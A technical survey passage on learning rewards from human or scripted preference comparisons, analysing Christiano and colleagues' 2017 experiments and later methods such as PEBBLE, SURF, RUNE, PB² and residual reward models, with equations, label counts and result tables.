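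How much damage this does depends on the algorithm. In Q-learning, the agent predicts the total reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, so outdated predictions lead directly to bad choices. They also take time to correct, because in one-step Q-learning a reward directly affects only the prediction for the action that led to it, and affects predictions for earlier actions through many further updates (Mnih et al., 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Q-learning agents usually also train on stored experience, where any recorded rewards come from older reward models. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) recalculates every stored reward after each reward model update.

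Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For each action taken, the basic update to the policy's weights $\theta$ follows

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(R - V(s)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed and $V(s)$ is the total that the agent predicted for that state. An action becomes more likely if it did better than predicted. In the example, $V$ is 20 too high, so for a while the update makes every action less likely, good or bad. But $V$ depends only on the state and not on the action, so these errors cancel on average and only make learning noisier. This protection is weaker in practice, because many versions observe only a few real rewards and use $V$ to estimate the rest of $R$.

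Christiano and colleagues explained their choice of policy gradients more simply, saying that these methods had already worked with changing rewards in imitation learning. For Atari they used A2C, a synchronous version of the algorithm by Mnih and colleagues. It runs 16 copies of the game, takes five steps in each, updates the policy and discards the data, so no old rewards accumulate.

For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Each update looks for the best new policy within a trust region, a fixed limit on how much its action probabilities can differ on average from the old ones. The method is based on a theorem that guarantees improvement if each update maximizes the expected gain minus a penalty on large changes. In practice, that penalty would make the updates far too small. At the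 discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues chose for the robots, its coefficient is about 159,000 times the largest possible advantage of one action over the policy's average. A fixed limit allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee. The theorem also assumes an unchanging reward, so it doesn't rule out a policy getting worse by the standards of the next reward model. Small steps do at least limit how much a temporary error in the reward model can change the policy.

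### Keeping the agent from settling too early

With a fixed reward, an agent can safely stop trying actions that have repeatedly turned out badly. If the reward changes, one of those actions may become the best, but an agent that no longer tries it won't find out. TRPO relies on small policy updates to keep the agent from settling on a few actions too quickly, which may not be enough when the reward keeps changing.

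The remedy is an entropy bonus, a small reward for choosing actions unpredictably. Entropy is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. For two actions, it is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.06 if the agent picks one of them 99 percent of the time. A2C already had this term, and Mnih and colleagues had found that it discourages settling too early on a poor policy. For TRPO, Christiano and colleagues added a bonus with a weight of 0.01, or 0.001 for the swimmer, and adjusted no other setting of the learning algorithm. The bonus is another reason to fix the scale of the reward, because if rewards grew tenfold, the same bonus would be a tenth as large relative to them.

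A changing reward can disrupt training even when it is small. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model revised the weights of an extra reward after each episode while several agents learned to cooperate. The extra reward was only about 5 percent as large as the main one, but training suffered because it changed faster than the agents' predictions could adapt. These conditions are much harsher than those created by a reward model that changes gradually as comparisons arrive.

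The evidence from preference learning is more reassuring. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a form of Q-learning, recalculating the reward whenever the agent revisited an old experience. This agent learned about as well overall as the policy-gradient agent, so policy gradients aren't essential. They also trained new agents from scratch on finished, fixed reward models. If changes in the reward model were the main obstacle, these agents should have done better than the originals, but they didn't do so significantly on any of the nine games.

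### Removing the ends of episodes

The rule for ending episodes can also reward a behavior by accident. Gymnasium's standard hopper task ends the episode as soon as the robot is "unhealthy", which includes falling. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives every step a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.995, a hopper that falls after 50 steps collects a discounted total of about 44, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 199. The agent learns to stay upright, although no judge has expressed a preference for it.

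According to the documentation of imitation, a software library that includes the method of Christiano and colleagues, episodes that vary in length can make comparisons between algorithms deeply misleading. In mountain car, the episode ends when the car escapes the valley, and in CartPole, it ends when the pole falls. A reward model for either task only needs to learn whether rewards should be positive or negative, so an algorithm that happens to favour the right sign will look better than one that favours neither. By default, the library therefore does not allow training a reward model from preference comparisons on tasks with variable-length episodes.

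Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings from the Atari games as well as the robot tasks. The game still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous game. For scripted labels, they replaced the endings with a penalty, as they had in the robot tasks, in every game except Pong.

Removing the episode endings makes the test fairer, but it can also change the task. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues removed the endings in the same way, and their agents never learned to surface. The agents received only the small penalty for running out of air, and staying down gave them more time to shoot enemies.

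## Results on simulated robots

After Christiano and colleagues removed the episode endings, the agents could learn what to do only from the comparisons. The researchers tested whether this was enough on eight MuJoCo tasks. The hopper, walker, swimmer, half-cheetah and ant have to travel. The reacher, a jointed arm, has to bring its tip to a target. In the last two tasks, a cart has to keep a single or a double pendulum upright. The researchers included the single pendulum for comparison because it is about as complex as the tasks in earlier work on preferences.

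### Scripted comparisons against the true reward

On each task, agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels. Other agents trained directly on the true reward with the same algorithm, TRPO. Christiano and colleagues ran every setting five times and averaged the results. (They also trained one agent per task with human judges.)

On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 scripted labels had average scores close to those of agents trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable and their scores varied more. At the contractors' pace, a person would need 35 to 58 minutes to make 700 comparisons.

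Christiano and colleagues showed learning curves but did not summarise the gap between agents trained on preferences and agents trained on the true reward, so it is hard to say how close their results were. In the later benchmark B-Pref, Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the preference-trained agents by that of agents trained on the true reward. A ratio of 1 means equal average returns, and 0.9 means the preference-trained agents fell short by 10 percent.

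With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is odd, since the script's answers contain only information already in the true reward. One conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues argued that scripted comparisons should do strictly worse, and wasn't satisfied with their explanation.

### Is the learned reward better shaped?

Their explanation was that the learned reward may be better shaped, meaning that it rewards the steps that lead to success as well as success itself. Suppose the true reward for the half-cheetah is based on speed. A strong push with the hind leg produces speed a few steps later, so clips with strong pushes tend to have higher total reward. The reward model may therefore assign some of the reward to the push itself. The agent then learns sooner to push hard.

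One theory explains how comparisons can produce such a reward, but it requires a judge who looks beyond the end of a clip. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so a script that adds up rewards scores them equally. Most people would prefer the first clip. The second agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so it has lost 4 units of reward compared with the best it could have done. This shortfall is called regret, and the first agent's regret is zero.

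Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if judges prefer the clip with less regret but the reward model assumes that they compare summed rewards. The model then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one. An agent that receives exactly this number as its reward can behave optimally by choosing whatever pays most right now. The learned approximation has errors, which can spoil this.

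This may help explain the good results with human judges, and another reviewer of the 2017 paper suspected something similar. It doesn't explain the scripted results, because the 2017 script compared summed rewards. Any shaping in those results must have come from the reward model's errors in assigning credit within a clip. More labels should reduce those errors, yet the learned reward's advantage over the true reward appeared with the largest number of labels. This doesn't rule out shaping, since more labels also reduce harmful errors, but it makes the explanation less plausible.

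Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards and added an entropy bonus when they trained agents on them, so the two groups of agents differed in more than the source of their reward. The researchers acknowledge that the scale or the bonus might explain the difference in performance.

A small gain over five runs could also be luck. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers ran TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average scores differed enough that a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Scores varied less on the hopper, where the 95 percent confidence interval for TRPO's average score was 2,854 to 3,076, compared with 999 to 1,464 on the half-cheetah. A small gain is therefore easier to believe on the hopper. A gain on several tasks would be harder to attribute to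 luck, but Christiano and colleagues report no significance test.

Later experiments didn't reproduce the advantage of learned rewards over the true reward. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a method that needs fewer comparisons, and compared it with a version of the 2017 method rebuilt with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm. The tests used a cheetah, a walker and a four-legged robot from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per setting. Even with up to 2,100 scripted comparisons, the rebuilt method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, the new method, which uses a different learning algorithm called SAC, matched but didn't beat SAC trained on the true reward. These results don't refute the 2017 finding, because the tasks and algorithms were different. A direct test would give the agents trained on the true reward the same rescaling and entropy bonus, and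 repeat both kinds of training many more times.

The near match at 700 labels doesn't depend on any of this, but the claim that learned rewards can be better than the true reward has much weaker support, at least when a script supplies the labels.

### A backflip and a one-legged run

Christiano and colleagues also taught two behaviours that the benchmark doesn't reward. They used the same settings and judged the behaviour themselves. The hopper learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright after each one. The half-cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. Each behaviour took less than an hour of human time.

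According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while it learned. If the judge watched 1,800 different 1.5-second clips, they saw 45 minutes of footage, or about 1 percent of that experience.

A backflip is hard to program, but it isn't impossible. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for it:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

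Here $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height and $v$ is its backward speed. $p$ is the sum of torque times rotation speed over the three joints, so it measures how hard the motors are driving the movement. The formula mostly rewards spinning backwards, and rewards it more when the robot is high up. It has no term for landing on the foot. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons.

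The developers reached that verdict by looking at two animations. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) measured how far a programmed reward can differ from what a judge wants. A person compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a drone attempting a powerloop, a vertical loop with the drone upside down at the top. Excluding ties, the person's choices agreed with the researchers' hand-shaped reward only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The policy trained on the person's choices flew the loop in simulation and on a real drone.

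### What a video can show

Videos can show failures that aren't apparent from a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* describes swimmers that get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve rises as if the robot were learning to swim, and only the video shows that it isn't. In *PEBBLE*, a walker reached the maximum score on the programmed reward while using only one of its legs. For the backflip, watching the robot turn over and land is better evidence than a high score from the learned reward, because the learned reward could be wrong.

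Christiano and colleagues write that the hopper flips consistently, but they don't report how many attempts succeeded or how many training runs produced a robot that could flip. A video of a successful flip doesn't show either number. The simulator records the angle of the torso, so they could have counted completed flips over several runs.

The people who trained the robots also judged the results, so they already knew what each robot was meant to do. Independent viewers might disagree about what counts as a good flip, or not recognise the half-cheetah's gait as one-legged running. Videos also don't show forces, and the hopper may be using torques that would quickly wear out a real motor.

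The camera angle can also mislead judges. For example, one simulated claw only seemed to grasp a ball. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth. Depth is less of a problem for the hopper, which moves in a flat plane that the camera views from the side.

### Clips against single time steps

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using 700 scripted labels and five runs for each variant. In one variant, the script compared single time steps instead of 1.5-second clips, which contain 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. Performance was much worse with single steps, and they concluded that single steps would need significantly more comparisons to match the clips.

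One likely reason clips work better than single time steps is that each answer constrains the rewards of many more states. The 700 comparisons cover 1,400 time steps when they use single steps and between 21,000 and 84,000 when they use clips. Any difficulty people have in judging a robot from a frozen image can't be the reason here, because the script that answers the comparisons reads the exact reward.

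A single step can also be unrepresentative of the whole behaviour. A good runner slows down between pushes, and a bad one may lurch forward just before it falls. If the script compares those two moments, it will correctly label the falling robot as having the higher reward, but that label does little to teach the reward model the difference between running and falling. Over a second and a half, the better runner will usually have the higher total reward.

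The result held up in *PEBBLE*, where longer clips also gave better results than single steps on the four-legged robot.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Human judges needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, the time per comparison grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true.

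### Comparisons against scores

In another variant, the script reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error. Totals give the model strictly more information than comparisons, since two totals determine which clip has the higher reward. Yet on the robots, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting totals.

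Christiano and colleagues think the reason is that the size of the rewards varies so much. Suppose a robot that falls has a total reward of −100, and two robots that run have totals of 10 and 12. A reward model predicts −90 for the fall and 11 for each run. The squared error is 100 for the fall and 1 for each run, so training concentrates on the fall, even though the model already scores it far below the runs and still scores the two runs equally.

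If the same model learns from comparisons, its predictions for the fall and either run differ by 101, and the loss on such a pair is practically zero. The loss on the pair of runs is 0.69, because the model predicts a tie. Training therefore concentrates on telling the two runs apart, which the agent needs in order to improve.

On Atari, neither approach was consistently better. The agents there received only the sign of each reward, so the numbers to predict didn't vary in size. Using only the sign wouldn't work for the robots, because running at 1 metre per second and running at 5 would both earn +1.

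If scale is the problem, scores on a fixed range should do better. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings from 1 to 10 along with comparisons, demonstrations and three other kinds of feedback. They found all six kinds broadly competitive, which fits that explanation. However, they trained each reward model in advance on 10,000 clips or state descriptions, so their experiment differs from the 2017 one in other ways too. On the swimmer and the ant, their agents still performed well below agents trained with the true reward.

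The 2017 experiment used a script that gives perfect scores, so it doesn't test whether people are better at comparing than at scoring. A person's scores would be less consistent, so comparisons should, if anything, have a larger advantage with human judges.

### How demanding the tasks were

The true rewards of all eight tasks are quadratic, so the experiments show that a neural reward model can recover a simple function from 700 comparisons without being restricted to simple functions, but not that it could recover a complicated one. Even OpenAI's handwritten backflip reward is only a third-degree polynomial.

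Leaving out the torque penalties also made the tasks easier to judge, because a person can't see torques. The script could have taken them into account, but then its labels would have contained information that human judges don't have. On a physical robot, the designer would probably have to keep the torque penalty as a programmed term and learn the rest of the reward from comparisons.

These results are from 2017. Later methods have taught the hopper a backflip from 50 human comparisons and trained policies that fly acrobatics on real drones. Researchers still use the older simulated robots, however. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses the same general type of reward network on the half-cheetah, ant, hopper and walker, with scripted labels, 16 or 28 percent of which are deliberately altered.

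## Reducing the number of comparisons

A person can make the 700 comparisons for one of the 2017 robots in less than an hour, but tasks that involve handling objects can take far more. *PEBBLE* used budgets of 25,000 scripted labels to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer and 50,000 to teach it to sweep an object into a hole. At the same pace, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons, so researchers have looked for ways to teach the same behaviour with fewer.

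### Exploring before the first question

The 2017 method used its first comparisons on clips of an untrained policy. PEBBLE's agent instead explores for 10,000 steps before the judge compares any clips. During this time, its only reward is a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

The bonus serves to increase the entropy of the visited states,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$$

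where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around the state $s$. A robot that lies on its back keeps returning to the same few states, so the density there is high and the entropy is low.

The agent can't compute $p(s)$ directly, but distances between stored states give an estimate. Let $d$ be the distance from $s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the $N$ states visited so far. If a state consists of $q$ numbers, a ball of radius $d$ has a volume proportional to $d^q$ and contains about $k$ of the stored states. The density is then roughly proportional to $k/(N d^q)$, and its negative logarithm is $q \log d$ plus terms that are the same for every state. PEBBLE therefore uses

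$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \log d$$

as the bonus, after dividing it by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

Unlike the novelty bonus Akrour and colleagues used in 2011, this one increases with the size of the change. Ten thousand steps are only ten episodes on the DeepMind Control Suite, so the robot is unlikely to learn to walk in that time. But the first clips the judge sees show a range of postures and movements, which are easier to tell apart than two falls. Exploring first also improved the reimplemented 2017 method on the walker and the four-legged robot.

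### Reusing old experience

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning it can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. Unlike TRPO and A2C, SAC stores its experience in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. PEBBLE's Control Suite experiments use batches of 1,024 steps, so with the usual one update per environment step, SAC uses each stored step about a thousand times on average.

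Faster learning indirectly reduces the number of comparisons needed. The judge answers a batch of questions every 20,000 steps, and a slow learner's behavior changes little between batches, so the judge has to answer similar questions again.

For each stored step, SAC adjusts its prediction $Q(s,a)$ of future reward to reduce the error

$$\bigl(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\bigr)^2$$

where $r$ is the stored reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ is the agent's prediction for the next state, including a bonus for unpredictable actions. As in Q-learning, $r$ may come from an outdated reward model.

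Suppose an early reward model gives a walker 0.8 per step for sliding along on its belly. After more comparisons, the model gives −0.2 for sliding and 0.4 for standing. The buffer contains 40 similar sliding steps, 30 with the old reward and 10 with the new one. Minimizing squared error on these steps gives a prediction equal to their average reward, 0.55 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's estimated total is about 55 for sliding and 40 for standing, so it keeps sliding, although the total for sliding under the current reward model would be −20. New sliding steps will outweigh the old ones only after the agent has done a lot more sliding.

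PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. All 40 steps then have a reward of −0.2, and the prediction for sliding falls towards −20. The steps from the exploration phase also get learned rewards instead of their novelty bonuses, so the agent can use them to learn the task. Relabelling takes computing time but doesn't require any answers from the judge. In *PEBBLE*, relabelling improved performance considerably on the four-legged robot with 1,400 scripted labels, and exploring first improved it further.

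### PEBBLE's label counts

PEBBLE tested budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels on the Control Suite, and with 1,400 its agent matched SAC trained on the true reward. At that largest budget, the script compared 140 pairs per session for the walker and the cheetah, so the labels ran out after ten sessions, or 200,000 steps. From then on, the agent trained on a frozen reward model.

On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC trained on the true reward. It used between 2,500 labels, for tasks such as opening a window, and 50,000, for the hardest tasks. The reimplemented 2017 method did worse on all six with a similar number of labels or more.

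The developers also judged clips themselves. They taught the hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons instead of the 900 used in 2017, a cart to swing a pole around with another 50, and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They give no success rates either, so the new backflip may be more or less reliable than the 2017 one.

### More training data from each answer

A judge who prefers one 60-step clip to another would probably give the same answer if both clips started a few steps later. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses this to turn each answer into many training examples. Each time the program trains on a pair, it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a piece of that length from each clip, choosing the two starting points separately. The pieces must be the same length because the Bradley-Terry model compares summed rewards.

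One answer then applies to 1,441 possible pairs of pieces. These pairs overlap so much that they provide far less information than 1,441 separate answers would, but they make it harder for the network to memorise particular clips. The label can be wrong if the judge's choice depended on something near the start or end of a clip, such as a stumble, that the cut removes.

SURF also trains on pairs that nobody has judged, which the replay buffer can supply in any number. If the reward model's predicted probability that one clip is better exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program treats the prediction as if it were the judge's answer. The loss becomes

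$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{judged}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[P > \tau]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unjudged}}$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.99 requires a lead of 4.6 in summed reward.

SURF trains the reward model on its own confident predictions. It makes each prediction from the full clips but trains on shortened ones, where the model may be less certain. The model therefore learns to be consistent across different cuts of the same clips. Training on the full clips again would hardly change it, because at a probability of 0.99 the slope of the loss is only 0.01. Confident mistakes also become training labels. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 admits more of them, and performance dropped at that setting.

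With 100 labels on the walker, SURF's two techniques each helped on their own, and using both helped most. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. On six Meta-World tasks, with budgets from 400 to 10,000 labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on every task given the same number of labels, and on four tasks it matched SAC trained on the true reward.

Park and colleagues also point out that SURF learned to open a window from 400 labels, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500. This comparison exaggerates the reduction, because PEBBLE's clips in that experiment were only 10 steps long. A judge sees 50,000 steps of behaviour in 2,500 pairs of 10-step clips and 48,000 in 400 pairs of 60-step clips. PEBBLE might also have succeeded with fewer labels, since 2,500 was the smallest number listed for that task. A fairer test is Park and colleagues' own run of PEBBLE with 400 labels and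 50-step clips, which reached a success rate of about 50 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for SURF.

### Exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE stops rewarding exploration once the questions begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, continue it with a method called RUNE, which rewards the agent for going where the members of the ensemble disagree. The agent maximises

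$$r_{\text{total}} = \bar r + \beta_t\,\sigma$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the three reward models' outputs and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and decays exponentially during training.

Suppose the three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one action, and −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 for another. Both actions have a mean of 0.3, but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.6. At the start of training, the bonus brings the totals to 0.305 and 0.330, so the agent slightly favours the second action. That action then appears in more clips, and the judge's answers can determine its reward. An unfamiliar posture earns no bonus if all three models already predict the same reward for it, but PEBBLE's exploration bonus would still favour it.

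The table shows success rates on Meta-World with scripted labels, as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
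| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |

RUNE is ahead in every row, but some of the gains are fragile. Four complete successes and one complete failure give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, so the whole difference on Door Close may come from a single run. Liang and colleagues also chose the best of three decay rates for RUNE but ran PEBBLE with its original settings. The gains are more convincing together than individually because they all point the same way. Exploration bonuses that ignore the reward models also helped, but less than RUNE.

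### Choosing which clips to compare

Researchers can also use an ensemble of reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. Christiano and colleagues drew a large number of random pairs, used each model to predict which clip the judge would prefer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If three models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that the first clip is better, either answer will contradict at least one of them, whereas if all three give 0.9, the expected answer will change the models little.

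PEBBLE instead normally selects pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5. This can waste questions, because the models may all predict 0.5 simply because the two clips look alike, in which case the judge's answer is nearly random.

Selection by disagreement has had mixed results. In the 2017 experiments, it performed worse than random selection on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over random selection on Atari. In *PEBBLE*, both disagreement and closeness to 0.5 beat random selection on the four-legged robot, but not on the walker or the cheetah. On Meta-World, they made little difference on the drawer-closing and window-opening tasks but generally helped on the others. *OPRIDE* (2026), which works with fixed datasets, found that disagreement was the best rule for one of the methods it tested.

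Ideally, the program would pick the question whose answer is likely to improve the agent most. This would require predicting how the policy would change after each possible answer, which takes far too much computation. Disagreement among the reward models is a crude substitute, because they may disagree most about a contorted posture that the agent will never adopt again, and an answer about that posture would not help the agent walk.

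### Comparing clips from several policies

QPA (2024) doesn't use the ensemble to choose pairs. It picks them at random from the current policy's recent behaviour, so the answers concern what the agent is doing now. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) describe QPA as the state of the art but find that it can get stuck. If the first few answers favour the wrong part of a maze, the agent goes there, its clips show only that part, and later answers can't correct the mistake. In their example, QPA was still stuck after 20 comparisons.

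PB² trains three policies on one shared reward model and asks the judge to compare clips from different policies. One policy, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for behaving differently. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i \mid s)$ that policy $i$ produced it. Policy $i$ then maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

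The logarithm is 0 if the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the state having come from policy $i$, and −1.1 if it assigns equal probability to all three policies. Each policy therefore receives a higher reward in states that the others rarely visit.

A policy could earn the discriminator's bonus by doing something distinctive but useless. To prevent this, PB² removes the bonus whenever a policy's return under the learned reward falls below 90 percent of the anchor's. After each round of questions, it also copies the anchor's networks to the other two policies and suspends the bonus for 5,000 steps so that all three can adjust to the new reward model.

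PB² can have a large advantage when there are very few comparisons. In an open arena where the agent has to reach the opposite corner, PB² had an average return of −211 with four comparisons, against −324 for PEBBLE and −406 for QPA. With ten comparisons, however, QPA was slightly ahead of PB², at −112 against −127. In a maze, PB² had the lowest average of five methods with 8 comparisons and the highest with 12, 16 and 20. Each average comes from only five runs, and the spread between runs was often large.

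On the Control Suite, Driss and colleagues used 100 scripted labels to train the cheetah to run or the walker to walk, 250 to train the walker to run, and 1,000 for the four-legged robot. PB² and QPA did about equally well when the labels were always correct, but PB² did better when the labels were random for pairs with similar returns. With returns counted as similar if they differed by less than 10 percent, PB² scored about 750 out of 1,000 on the walking task, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Training three policies seems worthwhile when the judge has trouble telling similar clips apart or can answer only a handful of questions. With a hundred labels from a reliable judge, random pairs from the current policy worked just as well.

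In another variant, Driss and colleagues kept the three policies but dropped the bonus and gave each policy its own reward model from an ensemble. If the reward models had differed much, the policies would have behaved differently and produced a similar variety of clips, but the variant performed about as well as QPA. This may explain why selection by disagreement so often fails to help. Three networks trained on the same answers may end up too similar to show what those answers leave undetermined. RUNE's results suggest that the remaining differences are somewhat informative, at least on Meta-World.

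### Correcting a rough reward

All these methods start with a reward model that has random weights, even when a designer could write down part of the reward in a minute. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from such a rough reward and use the comparisons to learn what it lacks:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\bigl(s,a,r_0(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r_0$ is the fixed prior reward, and $r'$ is a neural network that learns the remainder. The Bradley-Terry model compares the sums of $\hat r$, so the network only has to account for answers that the prior reward doesn't already predict.

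The researchers tried three kinds of prior reward:

- For the handwritten version on Meta-World, they added the distance from the robot's hand to the object and the distance from the object to its goal, and put a minus sign in front.
- GPT-5 wrote five reward functions from a description of the task, and the researchers kept the one that ran best.
- An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from 50 demonstrations.

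The program rescales the prior reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and limits the remainder to values between −1 and 1 on the assumption that the prior reward is roughly right. The remainder can differ by at most 2 between two steps, so the comparisons can reverse the order of two steps only if their prior rewards are less than two standard deviations apart.

On Button Press, a network trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons reached a success rate of only 20 percent, whereas using the same imitation reward as a fixed prior reached 100 percent. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the abrupt change of training objective, which can erase what the network learned from the demonstrations before it has learned enough from the comparisons to replace it.

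They tested the method with state vectors on four Meta-World tasks and two from the Control Suite, with ten runs each. On the Meta-World tasks, all three kinds of prior reward clearly beat PEBBLE, and the one from GPT-5 did best. The GPT-5 prior was less useful for locomotion, where agents learned more slowly with it than with a simple handwritten reward for keeping the torso upright. Adding a prior reward also improved SURF, so the two ways of saving labels can be combined.

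The normal schedule on Meta-World provided 50 scripted labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a run of 500,000 steps. Cao and colleagues cut this to as few as 5 labels per session, or 500 in total. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 percent, but the agents with a handwritten or GPT-5 prior still succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. The imitation prior did worse with such small batches, probably because the demonstrations covered only a small part of the states the agent visited.

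Agents trained on prior rewards alone never got above 60 percent on Button Press or Door Unlock. The method reached 100 percent even when the researchers reversed the sign of the handwritten reward, so that it penalised progress. This is possible because the network receives $r_0$ as an input and can learn that low values go with the clips the judge prefers.

Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation with scripted labels and tested them on a physical robot arm, using cameras to track a marker on the block it had to move. After 600,000 simulated steps, the policy with a prior reward picked up the block and carried it to a target in 85 percent of attempts, while PEBBLE's policy always failed. On an easier pushing task, the policy with a prior reward succeeded in 70 percent of attempts and PEBBLE's in 50 percent.

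In a test with human labels, five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the agent with a handwritten prior again learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation. The volunteers could ignore it, but their answers are weaker evidence about human judgement than answers based on the clips alone.

The label counts also leave out the designer's contribution. A prior based on the distances from hand to object and from object to goal already covers much of what Meta-World's true reward measures, while PEBBLE has to learn all of that from comparisons. A useful prior may be harder to find for a task like the backflip.

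### Are the label counts comparable?

On the Control Suite, most of the reduction came early. PEBBLE's experiments used 400 to 1,400 labels in 2021, and SURF trained the walker to walk with 100 in 2022. Driss and colleagues still used 100 for the same task in 2026, and their main improvement was handling unreliable answers. They left out Meta-World because its tasks often need 2,000 to 3,000 labels, which they consider unrealistic for human judges. However, SURF used 400 labels for opening a window, so the number needed seems to depend on the task.

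| Work | Benchmark | Scripted labels per task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | Control Suite | 400–1,400 | 10 | Matched SAC on the true reward with 1,400 |
| *PEBBLE* | Meta-World | 2,500–50,000 | 10 | Matched SAC on the true reward on six tasks |
| Park and colleagues | Meta-World | 400–10,000 | 5 | Matched SAC on the true reward on four of six tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | Meta-World | 500–10,000 | 5 | Mean success rates of 0.80 to 1.00 |
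| Cao and colleagues | Meta-World | 5,000 in 500,000 steps | 10 | Beat PEBBLE on four tasks, with a prior reward |
| Driss and colleagues | Control Suite | 100–1,000 | 10 | Level with QPA for a perfect judge, ahead for an unreliable one |

These numbers don't show which method is best, because a label can cover very different amounts of behaviour, as in the window example. On Drawer Open, PEBBLE's developers used at least 25,000 labels, whereas Liang and colleagues got a success rate of 0.94 from the same method with 5,000. But Liang and colleagues used clips five times as long, so their 5,000 scripted comparisons covered 500,000 steps of behaviour, as many as 25,000 comparisons of the shorter clips.

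The papers also average their scores differently. Cao and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, while Liang and colleagues report the ordinary mean. A method that succeeds fully in eight of ten runs and fails in the other two would get an interquartile mean of 100 percent but an ordinary mean of 80 percent.

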